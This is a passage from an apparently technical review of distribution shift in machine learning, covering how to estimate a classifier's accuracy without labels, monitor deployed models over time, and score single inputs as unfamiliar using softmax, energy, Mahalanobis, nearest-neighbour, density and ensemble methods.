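| R | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 5.6% |
| S | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.20 | infinite | 2.0% |

Q and R are equally far from P in total variation, but the error rate nearly doubles at Q and stays the same at R. Hospital S is infinitely far from P by KL divergence, yet the classifier does better there than at P, because S has none of the patients who are hard to classify.

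Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove the general version. Let r be the probability of a case in the new context divided by its probability in the old one, and let m be 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. As long as the new context contains only cases that could have occurred in the old one, the drop in accuracy is

E[(r − 1) m],

where the average runs over the old context. Every case that the model gets right has m = 0 and contributes nothing. Accuracy falls if the shift makes the model's mistakes more common and rises if it makes them rarer. Distances, by contrast, also include changes among the cases that the model gets right, which for a good model are most of them.

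They tested this on 14 datasets with two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, a margin that allows for chance. Seven shifts were harmful, and in the worst, on a forest-cover dataset, accuracy fell by 83.5 points. The other seven were benign, and in two of these accuracy rose, by 2.3 points on Diabetes Readmission and 9.4 points on Adult Income. The task in Adult Income is to predict who has a high income. The new cases were women, fewer of whom had high incomes in these data, so the answer "low income" was right more often.

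Standard tests for a shift raised alarms anyway. An MMD test, for example, flagged every batch from Adult Income and Diabetes Readmission, even though the models were doing better on them. Nguyen and colleagues built a detector that aims to flag only shifts that make a model perform worse. They take some old cases with known answers and a batch of new cases without answers, then briefly retrain the model's last layers to give the right answers on the old cases while changing its answers on the new ones. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict, and the loss on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are different, the model can change its answers on them with little effect on the old cases. The detector therefore raises an alarm when the loss on the old cases is unusually low.

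With TabICL, this detector caught at least 99% of batches on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the other, a heart-disease dataset. It did worse with TabPFN, catching only 19% of batches of tissue images from a new hospital. It never raised a false alarm on Adult Income, but it flagged at least 92% of batches on Diabetes Readmission with either model. The researchers tuned one setting of the detector on data from the shifts themselves, which a user facing an unknown shift couldn't do, though a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

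Even the detector's perfect record on Adult Income was partly luck. Its measurement rose in most runs, and only a fall triggers the alarm. With TabPFN on Diabetes Readmission, the measurement fell five times as far as it did on the tissue images, yet accuracy rose on Diabetes Readmission and dropped by 8.9 points on the tissue images. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor that uses only a model's representation of the inputs can perfectly separate harmful shifts from benign ones. They propose also checking for a drop in the model's confidence.

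### When the same inputs have different answers

If the classifier's error rate for each age group stays fixed, as we assumed in the table of hospitals, we can estimate its error rate at a new hospital without any labels from there. The method, called importance weighting, takes labelled cases from P and weights each one by the probability of its age group at the new hospital divided by the probability of that group at P. For hospital Q the weights are 0.4 for young patients, 1 for middle-aged ones and 2.5 for old ones, and the weighted error rate is 11%, as in the table. Importance weighting can't work if the new context has groups that the old one lacked, since there are no old cases to weight. Zheng and colleagues point out that new epitopes cause this problem. On their data, a standard method based on such weights predicted AUROCs that spanned only 0.13, while the true values spanned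 0.37.

Concept shift breaks the assumption because the correct labels can change while the inputs stay the same, as when "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight or diagnostic criteria change. The model's outputs and confidence then stay the same too, so more unlabelled data doesn't help. Detecting the change requires labels or outside knowledge of what changed.

A fault in a data pipeline can produce the same effect even if nothing has changed in the world. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which users will leave. Users who listen less are more likely to leave. If listening really declines, more users will leave, and the relation between listening and leaving can stay the same. But if the software fails to match some users with their records, it may record zero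 listening for people who listen every day. The data again show a decline, but many of the users with a recorded zero are loyal customers, so a zero no longer predicts leaving as it did in training.

They simulated both events and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. The other method they compared, based on optimal transport, pairs each new record with an old one and gives it the old record's label, which in effect assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

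| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but when the assumption was false, the estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues avoid this problem by using records from the pipeline, such as a log of which table joins failed, to reproduce the same faults in old labelled data.

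Concept shift is also plausible without a fault or new definition. Zheng and colleagues argue that the rules of binding can differ from one epitope to another, so that the inputs and the rules change at once. Researchers can find out how often this happens in a given field only by collecting labels in both contexts, because they need to compare similar inputs with known answers from each.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

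Classifiers usually assign a probability to each possible answer, and the highest is the model's confidence. Several methods estimate accuracy from confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of a labelled validation set from the old context, with an average confidence of 92%. In a new context, its average confidence is 84%.

The simplest method, average confidence, takes the 84% at face value. This would be right if the model were calibrated, meaning that it is correct on 84% of the cases to which it gives 84% confidence. Here it isn't, since it was overconfident by 7 points even on familiar data. Difference of confidences subtracts that gap:

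estimated accuracy = new average confidence − (old average confidence − old accuracy),

which gives 84 − (92 − 85) = 77%. Another correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, with the constant chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on the validation set.

Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy from the share of cases whose confidence exceeds a threshold, regardless of their exact values. If the model gets 85% of the validation cases right, the method picks the threshold that 85% of those cases exceed. Suppose this threshold is 0.70. If 74% of the new cases have a confidence above 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 74%. The method uses the number of cases below the threshold as its estimate of the number of errors, even though some of those answers are right and some answers above the threshold are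 wrong.

Measuring agreement between models requires a second model, trained separately on the same data. Two models can give different answers only if at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of new cases, their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be far higher, because cases on which both make the same mistake count as agreement. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that models with the same training data and design tend to make the same mistakes when the data shift, which makes their error rates look lower than they are.

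*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence methods on 197 shifts, of which 190 were artificial corruptions of small photographs and seven were collections of skin images from different institutions. The training data contained many examples of some classes and few of others, as medical data often do, so the researchers also tried a version of each method with a separate setting for each class. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

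| Method | One setting for all classes | One setting per class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence with temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Thresholded confidence with temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Their combined tool, MOVAL, averages several of these methods and had an error of 3.09 points, against 4.86 for the best existing method. They chose a different combination for each task and measure, so a user with a new task may see larger errors. Other measures of performance were harder to estimate than accuracy, with MOVAL's average error reaching 14.8 points for the F1 score, 15.8 for recall and 24.1 for precision. These measures often matter more in medicine, because when a disease is rare, a classifier can reach high accuracy by labelling everyone healthy. When a test set contained only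 the two rarest classes, the average error in estimating accuracy was 27.0 points with the standard methods and 21.7 with the class-by-class versions.

If a model's true accuracy is 85%, measuring it on 100 randomly chosen labelled cases gives a typical error of about 3 points, about the same as MOVAL's. A labelled sample also works for any kind of shift, including concept shift. Li and colleagues limit their tool mainly to shifts in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and recommend a small labelled sample when the shift may be more severe.

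In the radar study, three methods that estimate error from a network's confidence underestimated it most where the network failed most. Zang and colleagues trained eight networks to detect targets at sea, each on one recording, and tested each on 70 other recordings with different waves and weather. They grouped the results by true error rate and weighted the groups equally, so that the many easy recordings didn't outweigh the few on which the networks failed badly. With this weighting, the estimated error rate was off by 32 points for average confidence, 31 for difference of confidences and 27 for average thresholded confidence. The estimates were too low because the networks' confidence stayed high even when they were wrong.

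Zang and colleagues' own method reduced the gap to between 2 and 4 points by comparing the network's outputs with the proportions of labels in training. If 10% of the training cases contained a target and the network now reports targets in 40% of cases, then at least 30% of its answers must be wrong, provided that the true proportion is still 10%. Because the method assumes that the true proportions have not changed, it would count a real outbreak as a failure of the model in the earlier example of a pneumonia predictor that suddenly reports many more patients in January. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss errors that leave the overall proportions unchanged, as when a model systematically swaps classes.

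### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in a new context against its accuracy in the old one. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where accuracies bunch together. For many pairs of contexts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. At the time, this suggested that accuracy in a new context might follow a simple law.

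The new contexts included photographs from a repeat of the original collection process, photographs from a different source, artificial fog, and satellite images from later years. The line relating accuracy in the old and new contexts explained at least 99% of the variation (R²) for several of the photograph collections and 98% for the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along this line. Accuracy generally changed between contexts, but models that were more accurate in the old context were also more accurate in the new one.

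This relation differs from the one between distance and performance because it compares many models on one shift, whereas the immunology study follows each model as the data become more distant. The results can lie on a straight line even if every model's performance drops steeply. Using the line for prediction also requires knowing where it lies, which normally means testing at least some models on labelled data from the new context.

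The pattern didn't hold in several cases. On Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the old hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Guessing achieves 50% on a yes-or-no question. The spread remained after averaging over ten training runs, and applying stronger variations to the training images only reduced it. Adding random noise to photographs also weakened the pattern, but adding fog didn't. For animal photographs from new camera traps, the line explained 88% of the variation among models that had first trained on a large general image collection, but only 54% among those trained from scratch.

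Miller and colleagues partly explained the relation using bell-shaped data, where it depends on how the shift changes the spread of the data in different directions. Later researchers developed the idea into agreement-on-the-line, a method that estimates accuracy without labels by measuring how often pairs of models agree. Li and colleagues count it among the recent successes they plan to add to MOVAL. For a safety decision, though, Camelyon17 is the important case, because two models with the same validation score can differ by 45 points in the next hospital, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

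### Monitoring over time

A deployed system needs repeated checks, so false alarms accumulate. If an operator tests for a shift every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also delays real ones. Leest and colleagues note that engineers commonly track changes in the inputs even though these are only weakly related to loss of performance, so many of the alarms that aren't due to chance will be about benign shifts.

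If labels arrive, even late, it is better to test the errors directly. A sequential test does this in a way that allows the operator to look after every case. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. Start with a score of 1. Multiply it by 1.9 whenever the system is wrong and by 0.9 whenever it is right. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

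0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow on average, and with a lower error rate it tends to shrink. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues. The operator can raise the alarm at 20 and keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm below 5%.

If the error rate rises to 20%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 70 labelled cases. A benign shift doesn't set off the alarm, however strange the inputs look, because only errors raise the score. But with these multipliers, the score drifts downward in the long run if the error rate is below about 14%, so a small deterioration, such as a rise from 10% to 12%, would probably go unnoticed. Multipliers closer to 1 can make such a rise detectable, but only after many more cases.

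Waiting for the labels is the harder problem. As Leest and colleagues describe, a bank may learn of fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and a lender may learn of a default months after granting the loan. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day, its error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, and labels take 90 days to arrive. By the time the first label from after the jump arrives, the system has made 90,000 decisions and about 9,000 extra mistakes, and no other test could have shortened the wait. Some labels never arrive. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot default on it, so a lender sees only the mistakes among the people it accepted.

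When experts can establish the right answer at once, as with many medical images, paying them to label a random sample of recent cases avoids both problems. This doesn't work for recent loans, because nobody yet knows who will default. For months, the operator has to rely on estimates from the model's confidence or from old labelled data, which are valid only if their assumptions about the shift hold.

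## How can a system tell that a single case is unlike its training?

Monitoring can show that a whole context has changed, but someone who has to decide whether to accept one answer needs a novelty score for that one case. Most scores reuse numbers that the classifier computes anyway. A neural network first turns an input into a representation, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that researchers also call features. From these it calculates one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

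pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

A score can use the classifier's probabilities, logits or features. Other scores take more work because they need something extra, such as a separate model of the inputs, several copies of the classifier or a sample of new cases to train on.

Papers usually report the share of new cases that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Subtracting that share from 100% gives recall at a 5% false alarm rate, and all the recall figures below use that rate.

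### Scores from the outputs

The simplest novelty score is one minus the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this maximum softmax probability as a baseline, but warned that the probabilities are misleading. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits usually got a higher top probability than noise. A novelty score only has to rank new cases above familiar ones, and it can do that even if every probability is too high. The ranking was worse when the new cases were similar to the old. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 for detecting words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from weblogs, which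 are closer in style to newspapers.

Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (8, 5, 4) both give a top probability of about 0.94, although the second set is four units higher throughout. The energy score keeps this difference:

E(x) = −ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The logarithm of the sum, called the log-sum-exp, is about 4.07 for the first set and 8.07 for the second. The energy is the negative of this value, so the energies are about −4.07 and −8.07, and the first case counts as more novel because its energy is higher. Training raises the logit of the right answer on familiar cases, so low energy is a sign that a case is familiar.

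Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that the logarithm of the top probability equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp. Both terms tend to be large on familiar cases, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the signal. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a top probability of 1.00 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but the log-sum-exps were 11.19 and 7.11. Averaged over six collections of new images, replacing the top probability with the energy score, which uses only the log-sum-exp, raised recall from 49% to 67%. On pictures of textures, however, the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

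One weakness of the energy score is that some classes may get high logits whatever the input. *TriScore* (2026) therefore subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy.

### Scores from the representation

If the features place similar cases close together, a case unlike the training cases should lie far from them. But ordinary distance is a poor measure of how unusual a case is when the training cases spread out more in some directions than in others. Suppose they are centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. The point (2, 0) is twice as far from the centre as (0, 1), but it is only two standard deviations away, which is unremarkable, while (0, 1) is ten standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the spread in each direction, so it is 2 for the first point and 10 for the second.

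Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a novelty score for classifiers. They average the features f(x) of the training cases in each class c to get a centre, μ_c, and estimate one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features spread around their class centres. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest centre:

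M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of feature vectors and gives all the clouds the same shape. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that many networks violate both assumptions, largely because their feature vectors vary too much in length. In one network, images with short feature vectors got low novelty scores whether they were familiar or not. Müller and Hein therefore divide every feature vector by its length first, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). With one version of ResNet-50, a standard network, this raised the share of new images caught from 4.5%, slightly fewer than flagging 5% of all images at random would catch, to 55.5%.

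Nearest-neighbour scores avoid assumptions about how the training cases are distributed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) normalise the features, then measure the distance from the new case to its k-th nearest training case. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. With k = 1, a single corrupted training image could make anything similar to it look familiar. Across five collections of new images, this score caught an average of 71% of the new images, compared with 62% for Mahalanobis distance without normalisation. Mahalanobis distance caught more of the house numbers (91% compared with 72%) but far fewer of the photographs of places (17% compared with 52%).

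### Density models

A system can estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution and flag the improbable ones, but this can fail because some models assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Generative models such as normalizing flows can provide these estimates, since they learn a probability density over whole images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on images of house numbers. They measured improbability in bits for each of the 3,072 values that make up an image. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers only 2.39, a gap of about 3,300 bits over a whole image, so the model rated the house numbers as far more probable than the kind of image it was trained on. The same happened with two other kinds of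 generative model, but a model trained on house numbers correctly rated CIFAR-10 photographs as less probable.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an identity that helps explain this. For cases from any distribution Q, the average improbability under a model is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖model),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how varied and unpredictable its cases are. KL divergence is large if the model fits Q badly, as it should be for new data. But if the new images are much simpler than the training images, their low entropy can more than make up for it.

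A second difficulty is that the most probable point may be nothing like a typical case. In a standard bell curve with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies about 32 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of around e^500. A case at the exact centre would be very strange but still get the best possible score. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as a problem of typicality. Researchers disagree about how much it contributes to detection failures. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites some work that attributes them to errors in the estimated density, and other work that attributes them to low-level features that different datasets share. More powerful image generators haven't removed the problem. Li and colleagues scored images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.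 The model did reasonably well on pictures from the nature site iNaturalist but failed badly on textures.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. They should give similar answers where the training data constrain them and may give different ones elsewhere, so disagreement can indicate that the training data don't cover a case. Noise in the data can leave every network uncertain without making them disagree. If a photograph is so blurred that it could equally be a cat or a dog, they may all correctly give each a 50% chance, and more training examples wouldn't help.

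Entropy separates the two. Let p₁, …, p_M be the probabilities from the M members and p̄ their average. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + disagreement.

The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions. The table shows three ensembles of two networks each, with entropy in bits. The average prediction is 50-50 in all three.

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Total uncertainty | Average within networks | Disagreement |
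|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the two networks favour different answers, but the measure registers almost no disagreement because neither network is confident. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) discusses this known weakness and several alternative measures.

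Ensembles of five are common, and they take five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Versions that need less computation share most of their parameters, which tends to make the members too similar. Even separate networks can give the same wrong answer, as the radar researchers warned. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that nothing in an ensemble compares a new input with the training inputs, so agreement doesn't show that an input is familiar.

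Ensembles help more with some tasks than others. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained five networks on the records of intensive-care patients, then tested whether they could recognise newborns as unlike the training data. Disagreement among the networks had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the softmax score. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring uncertainty, compares many methods on ImageNet. Ensembles of ten networks clearly beat a single network at detecting images very different from the training set, but a single network was highly competitive at deciding which answers to reject as probably wrong.

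### Training on sample outliers

Developers can also show the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) add a second term to the usual training loss:

loss on familiar cases + λ × (average cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the output on outliers).

The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier, and λ sets the term's weight (0.5 for images). The researchers took the outliers from a huge collection of web images, after removing any that also appeared in the familiar data. The test used kinds of new image that differed from both the outliers and the familiar data.

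Outlier exposure raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 0.89 to 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.73 to 0.88 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A classifier of house numbers trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could also detect emojis and letters of the alphabet. Real and varied outliers seem to matter, because when Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise instead, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Liu and colleagues later used outliers to train the energy score, lowering the energy of familiar images and raising that of outliers. For CIFAR-10 this gave a recall of 97%, compared with 91% for the original outlier exposure.

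These gains depend on what the sample contains. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible result of training energy in this way is equivalent to a classifier that separates familiar cases from the sample outliers. This does not guarantee that it will recognise other kinds of new cases as unfamiliar. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random photographs were uninformative outliers for detecting manufacturing defects, where the new cases look almost exactly like the familiar ones.

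### What each score needs

Someone who uses a model through a service may see only its probabilities, and so can't compute most of these scores. Even energy can't be calculated from the probabilities alone, because adding a constant to all the logits changes the energy but not the probabilities.

| Score | Access to the model | Data for building the score | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities | None | None |
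| Energy | Logits | None | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Training cases with labels | None |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | Training cases, whose features stay in storage | None |
| Density model | None | Training cases | A separate generative model |
| Ensemble | Probabilities from every member | Training cases with labels | Several full training runs |
| Outlier exposure | Full access | Training cases with labels, and outliers | Fine-tuning or retraining |

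All of these methods also need some familiar cases that the model did not train on, to help turn a score into a decision. Diers and Pigorsch (2022) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that the system has to either accept the input or reject it.

### Setting the threshold

The standard way to set a novelty threshold uses only familiar data. If 1,000 held-out familiar cases are sorted by novelty score from lowest to highest, a threshold at the 950th score will flag about 5% of familiar cases. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its threshold for nearest-neighbour distances this way, after choosing an acceptable false alarm rate. Because the held-out cases are a sample, the true false alarm rate will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 2.2 points with 100. The cases must be held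 out because a network often fits its training cases unusually well, and a threshold based on those would flag too many familiar cases.

This procedure controls false alarms, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of new cases the detector catches. Even with random novelty scores, the same steps would produce a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate, and the detector would catch 5% of new cases. Testing whether a detector does better requires new cases, which a developer lacks before deployment. The false alarm rate also stays at 5% only while familiar cases keep the same distribution. If a hospital buys a sharper scanner, the detector may start flagging many scans that the model reads correctly.

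The lack of new cases also makes it hard to choose between scores or adjust their settings, and these choices can matter a lot. In its basic form, the original Mahalanobis method caught 55% of house numbers with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues raised this to 96% by slightly altering each input and combining scores from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation samples. They acknowledge that developers often can't tune a detector on new cases, and report that tuning without them worked about as well in their tests. Yet *BootOOD* (2025) reports that, for CIFAR-100, a multi-layer Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.66 on very different images and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on similar ones. The two studies used different familiar data and networks, so tuning may not fully explain the difference.

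Benchmarks often supply cases unlike the training data for tuning. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses these validation sets where they exist, following the benchmarks' official rules. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but a developer who doesn't know what kinds of unfamiliar cases will appear should expect worse results from any method with settings to tune.

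### How well the scores work now

OpenOOD, the most widely used benchmark for these methods, divides new images into near and far cases. Near cases resemble the familiar classes in meaning or appearance, and far cases differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). For ImageNet, the near datasets are SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain objects outside the 1,000 familiar classes. The far datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

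Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on all five collections and reported separate results per collection for three modern networks. The first two recall columns below show those results averaged by group. The last column covers all 44 networks and all five collections.

| Score | Near, 3 networks | Far, 3 networks | All, 44 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 42.1% | 63.2% | 47.3% |
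| Energy | 52.5% | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 39.1% | 78.8% | 51.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 79.6% | 57.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 56.0% | 84.9% | 65.1% |

Normalising the features made Mahalanobis distance the best score on average and the best for 30 of the 44 networks. Energy, which had done much better than softmax on CIFAR-10, did no better than softmax across the 44. Scores based on features beat scores based on outputs on far cases, but on near cases energy beat both nearest neighbours and plain Mahalanobis distance. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score, with recall for Mahalanobis++, the normalised version, ranging from 48% to 82% across networks.

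Two features of the test complicate these figures. Some of the "new" collections contain stray images of familiar classes, so a detector can be marked wrong for correctly treating an image as familiar. NINCO excludes such images, and the best recall on it was 82%. Many of the strongest networks had also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes the SSB-hard classes, before they trained on the 1,000 classes. The SSB-hard classes were therefore not entirely new to these networks.

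The gap between near and far cases also appears with models that learn from both images and text, which can compare a picture with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of unrelated words. For one such method, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 and recall of 82% on Textures, a far case, but 0.84 and 39% on NINCO, a near one. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the method separated handwritten digits almost perfectly, but its AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs was again 0.84. Recent gains on near cases can be small. *RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 methods and claims the best near-case result on a reduced version of ImageNet, improving AUROC by half a percentage point.

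A recall of 56% on near cases means missing 44 in every 100. If one case in a hundred is new, only about one alarm in ten will be real. A better threshold cannot fix some of these misses, for example when the features leave out whatever makes the case new.

### Applicability domains in chemistry and ecology

Chemists have long dealt with the same problem in models that predict a molecule's toxicity or activity from its structure. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD agreed on principles for validating such models for use in regulation. One principle is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability, which is the range of molecules for which its predictions count as reliable. The simplest way to define this domain is to record the lowest and highest value of each chemical property in the training data and reject any molecule outside those ranges. This method can accept a molecule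 whose properties are each within range but never occurred together in training, such as a very heavy molecule that dissolves easily, when the training set has very heavy molecules and easily dissolved ones but none that are both.

Another common measure, leverage, takes combinations into account:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x lists the properties of the new molecule, with a 1 in front for the model's constant term, and each row of X does the same for a training molecule. A usual warning level is 3p/n for n training molecules and p columns. With 100 molecules and four properties, p is 5 and the level is 0.15. Leverage is Mahalanobis distance in another form, since h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the distance from the average training molecule. A leverage of 0.15 here corresponds to a Mahalanobis distance of about 3.7.

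Ecologists face the problem when they use measurements from a limited number of sites to map, say, soil carbon across a continent. In 2021 Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed a dissimilarity index for each place on the map:

DI = distance to the nearest training point / mean distance between training points.

The distances here are between environmental conditions, not locations. Suppose temperature is the only variable and the training sites are at 10, 12 and 16 °C. The distances between them are 2, 6 and 4 degrees, with a mean of 4. A place at 18 °C is 2 degrees from the nearest training site, so its index is 2/4 = 0.5, while a place at 26 °C is 10 degrees away and has an index of 10/4 = 2.5.

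The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which the model repeatedly predicts some of the training sites after learning from the rest. Each held-out site gets an index based on its nearest neighbour among the sites the model learned from. If each site is held out in turn, the indices in the example are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The threshold is the highest index after removing outliers, which is 1 here. The place at 18 °C therefore falls within the area of applicability, but the place at 26 °C does not. Field measurements often come in clusters, and ecologists then hold out a whole cluster at a time. Otherwise every site would have a close neighbour, and the threshold would be too strict for a map that extends far beyond the clusters.

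The area of applicability is where the error rate from cross-validation should still roughly apply, so predictions inside it can be poor if that error is large. Meyer and Pebesma also weight each variable by its importance to the model, so a place that is unusual only in its rainfall gets a low dissimilarity index if the model barely uses rainfall. Plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores count every feature, whether or not the classifier's answer depends on it.

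## Why do detectors miss cases that are plainly new?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A person who knew only those three categories would still see that a dog didn't belong in any of them. The network was 95% accurate on its own three classes, but Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

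Li and colleagues argue that a better formula would not stop detectors from missing new cases. Output scores, such as the highest softmax probability or the energy, measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits. Feature scores measure how unusual the classifier's representation of the input is. Researchers use both to judge whether an input comes from a different distribution, but neither measures that. Inputs from a different distribution often do have uncertain labels or unusual representations, so detectors can do well on benchmarks, but an input can be new and still have an ordinary representation and a confident label.

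### Features that the task never required

A model may not learn to represent features that its training task doesn't require. A network trained to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks can do so using only features that distinguish animals from machines, and nothing in its training rewards it for learning how cats differ from dogs.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, work this out for a small linear model. Each input is a sum of two parts,

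x = y a + s,

where the label y is +1 or −1, a is the direction in which the classes differ, and s is everything unrelated to the label. The model turns x into features Ax, and training penalises large weights, as it usually does. Keeping any part of s adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best A ignores every direction except a. Now take a new input that differs from a familiar one by a change δ at right angles to a. Its features are

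A(x + δ) = Ax.

The input may look completely different, but its features are identical, and so is every score that depends on them.

Real networks discard less than this, though sometimes not much less. Yang and colleagues studied eight collections that each contain one kind of image, such as microscope slides, satellite photographs or food. What all the slides have in common doesn't help distinguish one tissue from another, so training gives the network no reason to keep it. In six of the eight collections, the features effectively varied in about as many directions as there were classes, out of 2,048 available. When the threshold on Mahalanobis distance was set to catch 95% of images from entirely different domains, 26% of familiar images were also flagged on average. That figure rose to 70% when the threshold was set to catch 95% of images from unseen classes in the same domain. *Don't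 Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing each class into a tighter cluster makes detection worse.

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes the same problem outside classifiers, in models that predict the result of an action. Suppose each extra unit of force moves an object 10 cm, but the model has learned that it moves the object 1 cm. With five more units than in training, the object moves 50 cm further, but the model predicts 5 cm. The predicted position is wrong by 45 cm but close to familiar positions, so a detector that checks it will accept it.

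### Information that detectors cannot pick out

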